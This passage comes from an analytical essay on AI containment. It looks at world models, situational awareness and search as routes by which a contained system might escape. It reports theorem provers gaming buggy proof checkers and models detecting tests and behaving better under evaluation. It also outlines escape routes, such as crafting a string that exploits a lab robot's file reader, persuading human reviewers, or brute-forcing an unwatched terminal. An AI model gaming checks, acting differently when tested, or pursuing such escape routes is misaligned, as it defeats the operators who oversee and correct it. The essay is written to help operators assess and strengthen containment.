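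The memory assumption is plausible, since modeling the room and the outside world together ought to take more space than modeling the room alone. To support it, Cohen and colleagues compared agents on ten tasks from a public leaderboard. Agents for tasks with more variables generally used wider neural networks, from 20 units for a task with two variables to 400 and 1,600 units for two tasks with 24. They call this evidence preliminary, and it doesn't cover the most important case, in which one environment contains the other.

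The guarantee applies only in the long run, and there is no fixed date by which the agent will have settled on a harmless model. Cohen and colleagues can offer only informal arguments about the period before then. This is a serious gap for an operator, because one escape in the first week could be enough to cause serious harm.

### A chess engine, a protein predictor and a theorem prover

Practical narrow systems have no such proof behind them, but their tasks and training give some idea of what they need to model.

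A chess engine must model how each legal move changes the position, and programmers usually supply this as exact rules. It must also evaluate the resulting positions, and it predicts the opponent's replies, generally by assuming good play. Nothing about the computer, the network or the spectators changes the predicted value of a move, so the engine does not need to represent them. Chess engines have been stronger than the best human players for about twenty years, and faster hardware and better search have only made them better at chess, so premise 2 does not follow from capability alone.

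A different source of training games could change this. An engine that learns from games against people might pick up how they play when they are tired. An engine that learns from games against another program might discover that certain legal moves make that program crash. Both engines would still only play chess, but winning would depend partly on the opponent's mind or software.

A protein-structure predictor, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, predicts a protein's folded shape from its sequence of amino acids. It has to model how sequence relates to shape, such as which parts of the chain end up next to each other. Training compares its predictions with known structures. Its predictions do not affect which example comes next, so knowing what people do with its output would not improve its score.

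The known protein structures contain some information about the people who determined them. Laboratories obtained many of the structures from crystals, and a protein can have a different shape in a crystal than in a living cell. A predictor trained on these structures learns to predict what laboratories record, which is a mild instance of Bostrom's worry that narrow data contain implied facts about other things. But learning about the habits of crystallographers is very different from learning about the network card of the computer that runs the predictor, and it's hard to see how protein data could connect the two.

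The drug system has a similar subject but is less insulated, because it receives the results of its own suggestions. If glowing molecules register as strong binders, a model that predicts the glow will predict the results better. Training then leads the system to model the measuring instrument, even if nobody gave it any facts about optics. The same applies to anything else that regularly affects the recorded results, possibly including how the robot's controller handles an unusual recipe.

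Theorem provers provide documented cases. Many recent ones are language models that write proofs in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program called the kernel checks each proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes how they work. The prover receives the proof state, which lists the known facts and the remaining goals. It writes a step or a complete proof, and the checker determines whether this made progress. The prover must model what each step does to the proof state and which known theorems might help. It seems to have no reason to model anything except mathematics.

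The score, however, comes from software, and software has bugs. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in versions of Lean before 4.20.0 that let the command *apply?* report success without producing a theorem that had passed the kernel's ordinary check. At least three proofs that DeepSeek-Prover-V2's developers had counted as successes depended on this bug. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) prints a suspect proof from the same prover. It looks like a standard proof by induction, but its crucial step tries several legitimate methods and falls back on *apply?* when they fail. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports nine distinct patterns of cheating in the output of a prover that had learned to game its reward.

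These proofs suggest that the provers had learned something about the checker as well as about mathematics, though it is unclear how much. A prover that had learned only that *apply?* often ends a proof would write the same text without representing the bug. Producing a fake proof also falls far short of gaining a network connection. But if a container relies on the checker to let only sound proofs out, the checker is part of the container, and something in the prover reflects one of the checker's flaws.

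Designers can also misjudge what their task tests. The kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its writer intended. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 benchmark problems and got 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these warnings, the checks produced a machine-verified demonstration of the fault, such as a counterexample to the statement. When designers conclude that a system doesn't need to model something, they are relying on the intended task, but the system is trained on the actual task, which may differ.

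### General models with narrow jobs

The provers are a mixed case, because a language model has usually learned about much more than proofs. A language model used only to write code is a clearer case. Its training text probably included manuals for operating systems, reports of security flaws and programmers' complaints about their reviewers. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, point out that coding assistants have a large amount of knowledge that coding never requires. Giving a model a narrow job limits what people ask of it and perhaps what it may send out, but does not remove this knowledge. For premise 2, such a model therefore counts as a general system.

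A company could avoid this by training a narrow system from scratch, but the result may be worse. According to Michaud and colleagues, the most competent systems in any particular field today are general ones. One of their experiments suggests a possible reason. Each input was a string of 64 bits, plus a few that named the task. In each of four easy tasks, a network had to tell whether a certain group of four bits contained an odd or even number of ones. In a hard task, it had to do the same for all 16 of those bits. Of 40 networks that trained on all five tasks, 27 learned the hard one, but of 40 that trained on the hard task alone, none had learned it after two billion examples. The successful networks probably learned the four easy tasks first and then combined the answers.

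Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and note that a self-driving car does not need to train on a broad collection of text. In their experiment, though, broad training made the skill learnable, which shows how a developer who wants only one skill can end up with a broader system.

Another approach is to train a general network and then remove what the job doesn't need. In a related experiment, Michaud and colleagues deleted as many neurons as they could while preserving one skill. After a little more training, an unrelated skill often partly returned, because the network had spread both skills over the same neurons. When they first trained the network with a penalty that pushes whole neurons towards zero, they could delete more of it, and in their main example the unwanted skill did not return. A company that wanted to remove everything a large language model had learned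 about computer security would need much stronger evidence that the removal had worked.

### When the task includes the container

Training a system on one task and one kind of data offers little protection if the task requires a model of computers, networks or people, since containers consist of these. A system that schedules jobs in a data center has to predict how programs use memory, disks and network links, and one of those programs may be the scheduler itself. A system that detects intruders learns from examples of people getting past network defenses. A system that selects advertisements has to predict what makes people click, and what it learns may also apply to the operators who review its output.

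How well the model generalizes still matters. The advertising system has millions of examples of people deciding whether to click on shoes, but it may have none of an engineer deciding whether to give a program network access. Skill at predicting clicks may not carry over to predicting the engineer's decision. The intrusion detector has to generalize less, because the defenses in its data may be the same type as those containing it.

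A narrow system can also be part of a larger one. In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) describe mathematical software as a "domain-specific oracle", a component that answers questions in one field. They argue that flaws in such a component are not inherently risky as long as people use it only in that field, but may be dangerous inside a system with more general capabilities, which might exploit them to manipulate its user.

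A prover that gets false proofs past a buggy checker is a nuisance to a mathematician. But suppose a general agent writes software, and its operators install whatever the prover and checker certify as safe. The prover still models only proofs and the checker, but the agent may model what the software will do once installed, and a false proof of safety would get that software installed. Operators who build a large system out of narrow parts therefore have to consider what the combination models as well as what each part does. This applies to Eric Drexler's later proposal to supply AI as a collection of separate services.

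## What language models know about the world and their own situation

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next piece of text from the pieces before it. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and operate software. This broad training makes premise 2 easier to satisfy, but a network might predict text about something without having a usable model of it, much as a student can pass an exam by memorizing answers.

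Researchers have looked for world models in trained networks in two main ways. They try to read the state of the world from the network's internal activity, or they give the network a new task and see how it generalizes.

### Reading the board from inside a network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs it traps. Because a disc may change color several times, a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds each square. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a network trained only on such lists. It learned to predict the next move without being given the rules or shown a board.

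Researchers use *probes* to find out whether a network keeps track of the board. A probe is a small program that learns to predict some fact, such as the color of the disc on a certain square, from the numbers the network computes while it processes a game. If a simple probe is right about games it has not seen before, the network's activity must contain that information. Probes showed that Othello-GPT's activity contained the state of the board.

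A probe can find information that the network does not use. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) tests whether the network uses it by editing the network's internal activity. Othello-GPT encodes each square as empty, "mine" or "yours", from the viewpoint of the player to move, instead of as black or white. With simple arithmetic on these codes, the experimenters could change the network's internal board and so control which moves it predicted.

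*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the experiment to seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5. All of them learned the layout of the board, with accuracies of up to 99 percent. These models are far weaker than those of late 2026, but the result still shows that learning to predict sequences can be enough to produce a model of whatever generates them.

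### Testing how a network generalizes

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network relies on a world model when it learns something new. They trained networks a little further on small artificial datasets and looked at what the networks predicted for inputs the datasets didn't cover.

For Othello, the researchers randomly labeled every position 0 or 1, trained the network on 100 labeled openings, and compared the labels it predicted for other openings. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. Two openings that reach the same position by different moves should get the same label, and openings that reach different positions should often get different ones.

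A *transformer* (the design behind most language models) trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating identical positions alike and 0.62 for telling different positions apart, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer with no earlier training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. So learning to predict moves had not made the network more inclined to generalize by position, even though its top prediction was a legal move 99.9 percent of the time.

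The network seemed to group positions partly by which moves they allowed, since it was worse at telling two positions apart if the same moves were legal in both. This is a natural shortcut for a network trained only to predict the next move. The network still seems to have learned something about the board. When Vafa and colleagues trained it further to report which color had more discs, it was right 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for a network trained from scratch.

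In their best-known experiment, the researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters (adjustable numbers) to predict where each planet would be next. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position. They then trained it further to predict the strength of the gravitational force on a planet, and used a program to search for the formula that best fit its answers. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The program found a different formula in each of five samples, and three of the five did not include the distance.

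It was possible to pass the test. When a simple method was given the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law from its answers all five times. One might object that a planet's mass doesn't affect its path in this simulation, so the transformer could not have learned the mass from the orbits. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two labeled points from each test orbit in the training data, so the transformer only had to account for distance.

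They concluded that the transformer behaves as if it had many separate rules of thumb, each working for part of the data. Such a network could predict very well what usually happens in a container and still be wrong about the effects of an output nobody has tried.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three large language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, labeled "outcome", and had to fill in the force at the rest. Most of the results were poor. All three models could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, so they probably failed to recognize that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and the companies that made these models have all released several generations of stronger ones since.

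### Results from 2026

A network can contain information that its outputs don't reveal. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, trained Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model from 2024, to write plans for stacking blocks and delivering packages. About 99 percent of its plans reached the goal on problems like those in its training. Probes could tell almost perfectly whether a possible next action was allowed. They could also read some facts about the situation, such as whether the robot arm was empty, but they were poor at reading which block was on top of which. Emami and colleagues therefore describe the world model as only partially recovered.

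They also checked whether the model gave every allowed action a higher probability than every forbidden one. Models trained on random sequences of allowed actions did this in about 81 percent of cases, but models trained on optimal plans did it in only about 9 percent. Probes worked well on both, so someone who looked only at the output probabilities of the models trained on optimal plans would have wrongly concluded that they could not tell allowed actions from forbidden ones.

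The planners did not generalize far beyond their training problems, which had three to five blocks. Even the best group reached the goal in only 59 percent of problems with six blocks and 6 percent of problems with ten. Much stronger models than Gemma 2 9B existed at the time of the study, so these failures are weak evidence about the limits of current models.

*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, using Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations grow, trade and fight. The models read reports on a game in progress and do three kinds of task: forecast quantities such as a civilization's wealth, infer hidden facts such as how aggressive its ruler is, and predict the effects of an edit to the game, such as altering a treasury. Running a saved game with and without the edit shows its real effect.

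A score of 100 stands for an ideal predictor that knows everything about the game except future random events. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 29, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 51 when it had tools and a manual on the game, so much of its earlier shortfall came from lacking knowledge of this game and a way to apply it.

In the main setting, all eleven models were worse at predicting the size of an edit's effects than a predictor that always answers "no change". Most predicted the direction of the effect better than chance, but they often got its size badly wrong. They also generally changed their forecasts about as much after a dummy edit as after a real one. Li, Yu and colleagues call current models "competent trend extrapolators but weak causal simulators". To find an escape route by prediction, a system has to work out what an unusual action would change, and skill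 at extending trends does not help much with that. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since this test, so the scores may already be out of date.

Language models predict much more accurately when they get feedback. *World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to predict how small simulated worlds would develop. It scored the predicted changes from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a model listed every correct change and nothing else. The better models scored between 0.56 and 0.72 when they were given the full rules. All eight scored between 0.03 and 0.15 when they were given only brief descriptions of the rules. Their scores rose to between 0.16 and 0.53 when they could also act and see the true result after each step. The eight included Qwen-3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Luna but no Claude model.

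This difference matters for container design because an agent that can type commands and read the replies has thousands of chances to correct its picture of the robot's controller, while a system that sends out one list a week and gets test results back has few.

Developers can also ask a model to write its world model as a program. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tested five language models this way, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Of 134 valid programs for games, only 28 matched the reference exactly, and the usual error was adding structure that the reference lacked. Some of these differences are harmless, since a game can have several reasonable descriptions. But an agent that adds structure to its world model of a container may find exits there that the real container does not have.

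*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) argues that agents based on language models have only implicit world models, fragmented across the network's weights, its instructions, stored notes, tools and the code that runs the agent. It also argues that these agents have a fragmentary model of themselves and largely lack a model of cause and effect. It illustrates this with a coding agent that fixes a bug and then reintroduces it with its next edit, because it has no record of what it did before.

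Upreti and colleagues report no experiments of their own, but the results on edits in Freeciv fit their claims about cause and effect. They recommend moving the world model into explicit records that developers can inspect. This would help a container's operators see what an agent has represented, but it would probably also make the agent better at planning.

### Whether models can tell that they are in a test

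Three pieces of knowledge matter most for containment: that the system is an AI running on a computer, what such computers are usually like, and whether it is currently being tested or used for real. Researchers call this knowledge *situational awareness*. Current chatbots almost certainly have the first piece, since developers train them to describe themselves as AI systems and the instructions that come with each conversation often repeat it.

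Researchers have tried to measure situational awareness in language models since at least 2023, when Berglund and colleagues published *Taken out of context*. Vafa and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that models can infer facts from information scattered through their training text and apply them to new tasks. In 2024, Laine and colleagues introduced the Situational Awareness Dataset, which divides situational awareness into seven components. One part of the dataset requires models to classify short excerpts as coming from a test or from real use.

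*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) traces the first informal observation of test awareness to Claude 3 Opus in 2024. Its developers had hidden an out-of-place sentence in a long text for it to find, and it remarked that the sentence might have been "inserted as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well language models can tell tests from real use. They showed nine leading models 1,000 records of AI conversations and agent sessions from 61 sources. The usual score for this task is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so guessing gives 0.5 and telling them apart perfectly gives 1. The best model scored 0.83 overall, and the best score on agent sessions alone was 0.95.

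*EvalDetectBench* updates this measurement with 413 records of tests and 333 of real use. It chooses up to five questions for each model from a list of 20, because the wording that works best for one model can do little better than chance on another. Some questions are direct, and others are indirect, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would harm anyone. The twelve models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) had the highest score in its family. All three have since had stronger successors, so current scores are higher if the trend has continued.

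These scores measure how well a model can tell the difference when asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, assuming it answers honestly, which nobody has checked. There is also evidence that models notice unprompted. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from mentioning such a suspicion in 20 percent of cases to 80 percent during its training. These counts are lower limits, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

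Models also mistake real use for tests. In a separate check, six models classified real coding sessions as tests about half the time. The result depended heavily on which model had produced the session, and all six judged sessions by Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic. Part of what looks like awareness of testing may therefore be a reaction to the style of the model in the session.

A model's judgment about whether it is being tested can weaken containment. If it recognizes a test, it may behave better than it would in real use, which makes the container look safer than it is. It may also mistake real use for a simulation and do harmful things because it assumes they have no consequences.

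### Where the knowledge comes from

A language model can learn about containers without anyone deciding to teach it. Suppose its training text includes records of people typing commands into a computer. To predict the line that follows a command, the network has to predict what the command does. Over millions of such records, representing files, permissions, running programs and network connections improves its predictions, just as representing the board improved Othello-GPT's.

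Language models learn much of the rest from manuals, reports of security flaws and instructions for isolating one program from another. AI laboratories also publish accounts of how they test their models, including which benchmarks they use and what those look like. People write these texts for human readers, but a model can combine facts from all of them. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues have released their questions and dataset publicly, so both could end up in the training text of later models.

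Some developers now teach models about computers on purpose. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes training a model on more than ten million records of agents at work so that it could predict how a computer would respond to each action. The records included public recordings of terminal sessions and logs of agents' tool use. This training also made agents better at several other tasks, which gives developers a commercial reason to continue.

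Text mostly teaches a model what is typical. If the drug company replaced its narrow system with a general language model, the model would start with a good idea of how laboratory robots read files and what flaws their software often has. It would not know which controller this company had bought, or that somebody had connected that controller to the network. It would have to learn these facts from what it observed, or guess.

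### Why an average score says little about the container

The Qwen team also tested how well existing models predict a computer's responses. Each model received the history of a real session and the agent's next action, and had to write what the computer would return. Another language model compared the prediction with the real response. Anything that followed strictly from the action, such as the contents of a file, had to match exactly, but details that nobody could predict, such as the time of day, only had to be plausible. The table gives three models' scores out of 100.

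| What the model had to predict | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Results of web searches | 35 | 37 | 30 |
| Responses of a text terminal | 59 | 54 | 52 |
| Responses during software engineering | 64 | 66 | 59 |
| Screens of a desktop computer | 67 | 69 | 67 |
| Average over all seven areas | 57 | 58 | 55 |

The three averages are within four points of each other, while each model's scores for desktop screens and web searches are more than 30 points apart. This gap is partly due to the difficulty of the tasks, since search results depend on many facts about the outside world, whereas a program's output often follows from its code. But containers consist largely of software, where the models do relatively well.

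A system's average accuracy is the wrong measure for operators because an escape route depends on only some parts of a container. A system with a good model of the file reader in the robot's controller can find a string that disrupts the controller, even if it is bad at predicting planetary forces, Freeciv games and the two chemists' behavior. Persuading the chemists would instead require a good model of them, and a route that involved both steps would require both models.

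The operators would therefore have to test the model separately on each part of their own container. Good predictions would show that premise 2 holds for that part. Poor predictions would be weaker evidence that the premise fails, because a network can contain information that does not appear in its outputs, as Emami and colleagues found.

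## Why a better search finds outputs that people did not anticipate

A system may know exactly how the robot's controller reads files and still produce only ordinary lists. Premise 3 is that a better search over what the system knows finds outputs that people did not anticipate. This claim is easy to defend for chess but harder to defend for a container made of software, rules and two chemists.

### Predicting a better player

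IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and its programmers could not have predicted its moves exactly. Anyone able to predict them could have played at least as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, calls this *Vingean unpredictability*, after Vernor Vinge.

The argument is sound, but it rules out only a perfect forecast. A club player can guess many of a grandmaster's moves, because many are forced or obvious. As Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* points out, Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win, so they could predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves. Similarly, the drug company can be fairly sure that the weekly list will score well on whatever the training rewarded, without knowing what other effects the list will have.

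A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* asked whether somebody could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by working through all of its calculations on paper. This is possible in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, and a person who examined one a minute without sleeping would take 380 years to reproduce one second of its play.

It is quicker for operators to run the system and read the output before anything acts on it. The two chemists do this every week, so they don't need to predict what will be on the list, but they do need to predict what using it will do. The chess argument doesn't help much with predicting effects, because anyone who knows the rules can see what a chess move does to the board.

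### Tic-tac-toe, chess and air conditioners

A system is *cognitively uncontainable* when people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in mind. A system that outplays people can be uncontainable in this way, but only if the domain is large enough. Tic-tac-toe is too small. It has only 255,168 possible games, and a careful child can learn never to lose, so no opponent, however intelligent, can do better than draw against that child.

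A *rich domain* is too large and irregular for people to check every good strategy or rule out outcomes. Chess on paper fits only half of this description. It has roughly 10⁴⁴ possible positions, so nobody can check every good strategy, but its rules let people rule out outcomes such as a bishop leaving the board.

In a real room, the rules exclude much less. A player who wants to win could annoy the opponent, offer sweets in exchange for a bad move, swap two pieces while nobody is looking, or pay the referee. None of this takes skill at chess, but the player must be able to act in the room and know something about opponents and referees. An older version of Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* makes the same distinction using the example of a novice playing against a strong chess program. The novice cannot imagine everything the program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach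 out and knock the board over.

Containers are more like the room than the board. If the robot's controller accepts files of 1,000 characters, with 256 possible values for each character, there are about 10²⁴⁰⁸ possible files. That number alone doesn't make the controller dangerous. A very simple file reader might treat nearly all of those files the same way, so people could rule out outcomes without checking every file. They probably couldn't do that with an old, complicated file reader.

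A system is *strongly* uncontainable if it can use facts that people don't know, so that they would not recognize its strategy as a good one even if they saw it. Arbital's example is somebody in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. They would understand bringing in cool water from the river. But even after studying a sketch of an air conditioner, they would not expect it to cool anything, because they don't know that a gas heats up when compressed and cools down when it expands.

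This is the version of the idea that matters for the two chemists, who see the whole list and may still approve the odd string. But their ignorance is much easier to fix than that of people in the 11th century. A programmer who had worked on the controller might recognize the string at once, so the company could hire one as a third reviewer. Many outputs that one reviewer can't understand probably fall within someone else's specialty. The air conditioner is a better analogy for a system that has discovered something no human specialist knows, which is much harder for the system to do.

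### Known physics and uneven abilities

One argument for expecting strong uncontainability is historical. People in the 11th century could not have foreseen the technology of the 21st, and it would be surprising if the present generation were the first to know everything that matters. One objection is that people now know some domains very well. For example, chemists understand reactions well enough to say that no recipe of ordinary, non-radioactive reagents will turn lead into gold, so even a more intelligent system with a better search could not find one.

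The objection is right about such outcomes, and operators can rely on physical limits. A computer without power does not run, and no signal travels faster than light. But most of the escape routes described so far use only familiar physics. Lampson's programs passed messages through file locks, and the string in the recipe exploits an ordinary programming mistake. Both are physically possible, so operators have to rule them out by knowing their own equipment, but they usually know it much less well than chemists know chemistry.

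Another objection is that premise 3 assumes intelligence falls on a single scale, with future machines above people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject this assumption in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and no natural way to weigh them against each other, so any single score is arbitrary. They expect AI systems to remain "strange", with superhuman ability at some tasks and surprising errors at others, sometimes within the same field.

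This undermines a simple version of the argument, that a system smarter than people is unpredictable to them in everything. A program's skill at chess is no evidence that it can deceive a chemist. Chilson and Schwitzgebel state the general rule that excellent performance on one type of task does not justify assuming broad abilities beyond it. Operators would therefore have to measure a system's search ability in the domains that make up the container, as they would its world model.

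But the objection also gives operators a new worry, since Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it plausible that the stranger an intelligence is, the more easily people fail to appreciate what it is doing. They discuss image classifiers, which can mistake one object for another after changes to the picture that people cannot detect. Critics took these errors as proof that the classifiers understand nothing. According to Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2019 experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues support a different reading, that the classifiers respond consistently to real patterns in the images that people cannot see.

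A system of this kind could be worse than people at most things and still find an output they would miss. Arbital also allows for this, because a less competent system may search a part of a rich domain that people find difficult. So a system's silly mistakes are poor evidence that its operators can foresee what it will do.

### Surprises without a world model

Some of the best-documented surprises come from *evolutionary algorithms*, programs that had no world model and no intelligence in any ordinary sense. They start with random designs, test them, keep the ones that score best, and make new designs by combining and randomly altering those. They repeat this for many generations without predicting anything.

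In 1996, Adrian Thompson used this method to produce a circuit, on a small corner of a reprogrammable chip, that could tell a slow electrical signal (1 kHz) from a fast one (10 kHz). An engineer would normally have included a clock or a timing circuit made of resistors and capacitors, but this circuit had neither. According to Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, it relied on loops and on a subtle analog property of the chip, possibly stray capacitance, which delayed signals by different amounts depending on their frequency. Ordinary design rules forbid using either. Thompson also found that the circuit did not work properly without a few cells that had no wired path to the output.

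Layzell then tried to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm could connect ten transistors in any way through a board of electronic switches, but it had no capacitors, which oscillators usually use to keep time. No circuit oscillated in early trials, so Layzell changed the scoring to also reward a strong output, even if it was only noise.

Of 20 runs, ten produced oscillators within 1 percent of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well, but the experimenters found that they were not stable oscillators. The algorithm had, in effect, built a radio, which used the copper tracks of the circuit board as an aerial to pick up radio waves from computers in the laboratory and then amplified them. These signals were steady enough to pass for oscillation during the two milliseconds of each measurement.

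Another circuit in the same laboratory worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because the oscilloscope connected it to ground. Some of the oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Bird and Layzell concluded that this kind of search may exploit any physical property that affects a circuit's behavior, anywhere in its surroundings.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects dozens of stories from researchers. In one, students wrote programs to play a kind of tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. An evolved program learned to make moves extremely far from the other pieces. Its opponents ran out of memory and crashed when they tried to expand their representation of the board to include the distant move, so the evolved program won.

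Another story in the collection more closely resembles containment. To stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, the biologist Charles Ofria tested each new mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction slowed for a while and then sped up again, because the organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received the test environment's inputs. They passed the test and then reproduced quickly in the main simulation, although nothing in them represented Ofria or his purpose.

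These cases show that even a crude search can produce outputs that people did not anticipate. They are weaker evidence about escape, because the radio did not pass any limit built to contain it, although it did use a connection to the computers that nobody had intended. The collection also consists of stories that researchers thought worth telling and leaves out the thousands of runs that did nothing unusual, so it can't show how often evolutionary algorithms surprise people.

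### Search by trial and search by prediction

Layzell's algorithm had to build each circuit before scoring it, so the experimenters could examine the results with an oscilloscope, which is how they discovered the radio. A *planner* uses a world model to score candidates by prediction and acts only on the best one. Vinge pointed out that running "what if's" in this way is much faster. But most of a planner's failures happen inside the system, where people may not see them, so the first attempt they see may be its best.

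Suppose exactly one of a million possible strings upsets the robot's controller. A system without a model that tries a new string each week may need up to a million weeks, or about 19,000 years, and the chemists would see a peculiar recipe every week. A planner with a perfect model of the controller can use the model to test every string before sending anything, then include the right one in its first list.

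This works only if the model is extremely accurate. Suppose it recognizes the right string but also wrongly approves 1 percent of the others. The planner then has about 10,000 candidates, only one of which works, and finding it could take up to 190 years of weekly lists. A false-alarm rate of 1 percent would be excellent in most jobs, but it is too high when only about one string in a million works.

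The speed of the output channel matters as much as the model. If an agent can type one string a second into a terminal, it can try all million strings in under 12 days without a model. With the imperfect model, it needs less than three hours. Both methods leave a record of failed commands, but a busy computer system produces so many that nobody may look at them. A fast channel may therefore make a model unnecessary if nobody inspects it. Using a slow channel and having people inspect it takes away most of the advantage of an imperfect model.

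Search by trial also has the advantage that it can use things nobody has modeled. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not, in practice, have produced their radio. Whoever writes a simulation includes only what seems relevant and decides in advance how the surroundings can affect the circuit. If the writer leaves out the radio waves in the room, no circuit in the simulation can receive them. When Layzell simulated one of the successful oscillators, with all the stray capacitance that the real circuit should have had, it did not oscillate.

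The same limit applies to a learned world model. A planner can find only routes made of things its model represents, but it may combine those things in ways that no person has considered. The most capable arrangement uses both methods, so the system predicts the results of possible actions, tries the most promising one, observes what happens and corrects its model. An agent with a terminal already works roughly like this.

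### When the model is wrong

A plan with many steps needs many correct predictions. If a system predicts each of ten steps correctly with a chance of 0.9, and the errors are independent, all ten predictions are right with a chance of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. With twenty steps it is about 12 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of getting ten steps right, the system needs to be right about each one roughly 99 percent of the time. (If the errors tend to occur together, the chance of a flawless plan is somewhat higher.)

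Long escape routes are therefore much less likely than short ones to work on the first attempt. This is a reason to put several independent barriers in the way, but it gives weaker support for trusting any particular container, since some routes have only one or two steps.

Search makes this worse for the planner because it picks the candidates with the highest predicted scores, and a candidate can score highly either because it is good or because the model overestimates it. Suppose the drug system scores molecules that all bind equally badly, and its errors follow a bell curve. The top-scoring molecule out of ten will appear about 1.5 standard deviations better than it is, and the top-scoring molecule out of a billion about six. If a few molecules are outstanding, a larger search will still help to find them, but otherwise it will mostly find the model's largest errors.

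Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) saw this happen in *World Models*. They trained a network to predict what would happen in a simple video game where the player dodges fireballs thrown by monsters at the other end of a room. They then trained an agent entirely inside the network's predictions. The agent found ways of moving that prevented the predicted monsters from shooting. If a fireball began to form, the agent moved in a way that made the fireball disappear.

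When the network's predictions were least random, the agent survived for nearly 2,100 time steps in the predicted game, about the maximum. In the real game it survived for about 190, slightly fewer than an agent that moved at random. Ha and Schmidhuber then made the predictions more random, so that the agent could not rely on any one mistake in them. This made the predicted game harder, and the best agent survived for about 1,100 steps in the real one.

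If an agent tried to leave its container through an exit that exists only in its world model, it would behave oddly and fail, which could warn operators who were watching. An inaccurate model therefore offers some protection, but operators can't count on it staying inaccurate because developers have strong commercial reasons to improve it.

Feedback during the attempt reduces both problems. Suppose each of the ten steps has a 90 percent chance of working, and the system can see when a step has failed and try again without harm. With three spare attempts in total, its chance of completing all ten steps rises from 35 percent to about 97 percent. The agent in the video game would also have learned, after a few real fireballs, that its way of preventing them did not work.

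However, the failures that give the system feedback can also expose it. It still has only a 35 percent chance of getting through without a visible failure, so operators have something to notice in about two cases out of three. Some steps also allow no second attempt. If the chemists catch one suspicious recipe, they will probably read the next list more carefully, and a plan that depends on their inattention becomes less likely to work. To make every failed step have this effect, operators need to detect failures and respond before the system tries again.

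### How new the outputs of current systems are

Evolved circuits and an agent in a simple video game are weak evidence of how well current AI systems search. Mathematics provides much better evidence, because mathematicians keep lists of unsolved problems. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis with help from the company's internal Claude models.

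AI systems, alone or with people, resolved 88 of the top 300 problems in 2026, and people without AI resolved seven, according to Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026).

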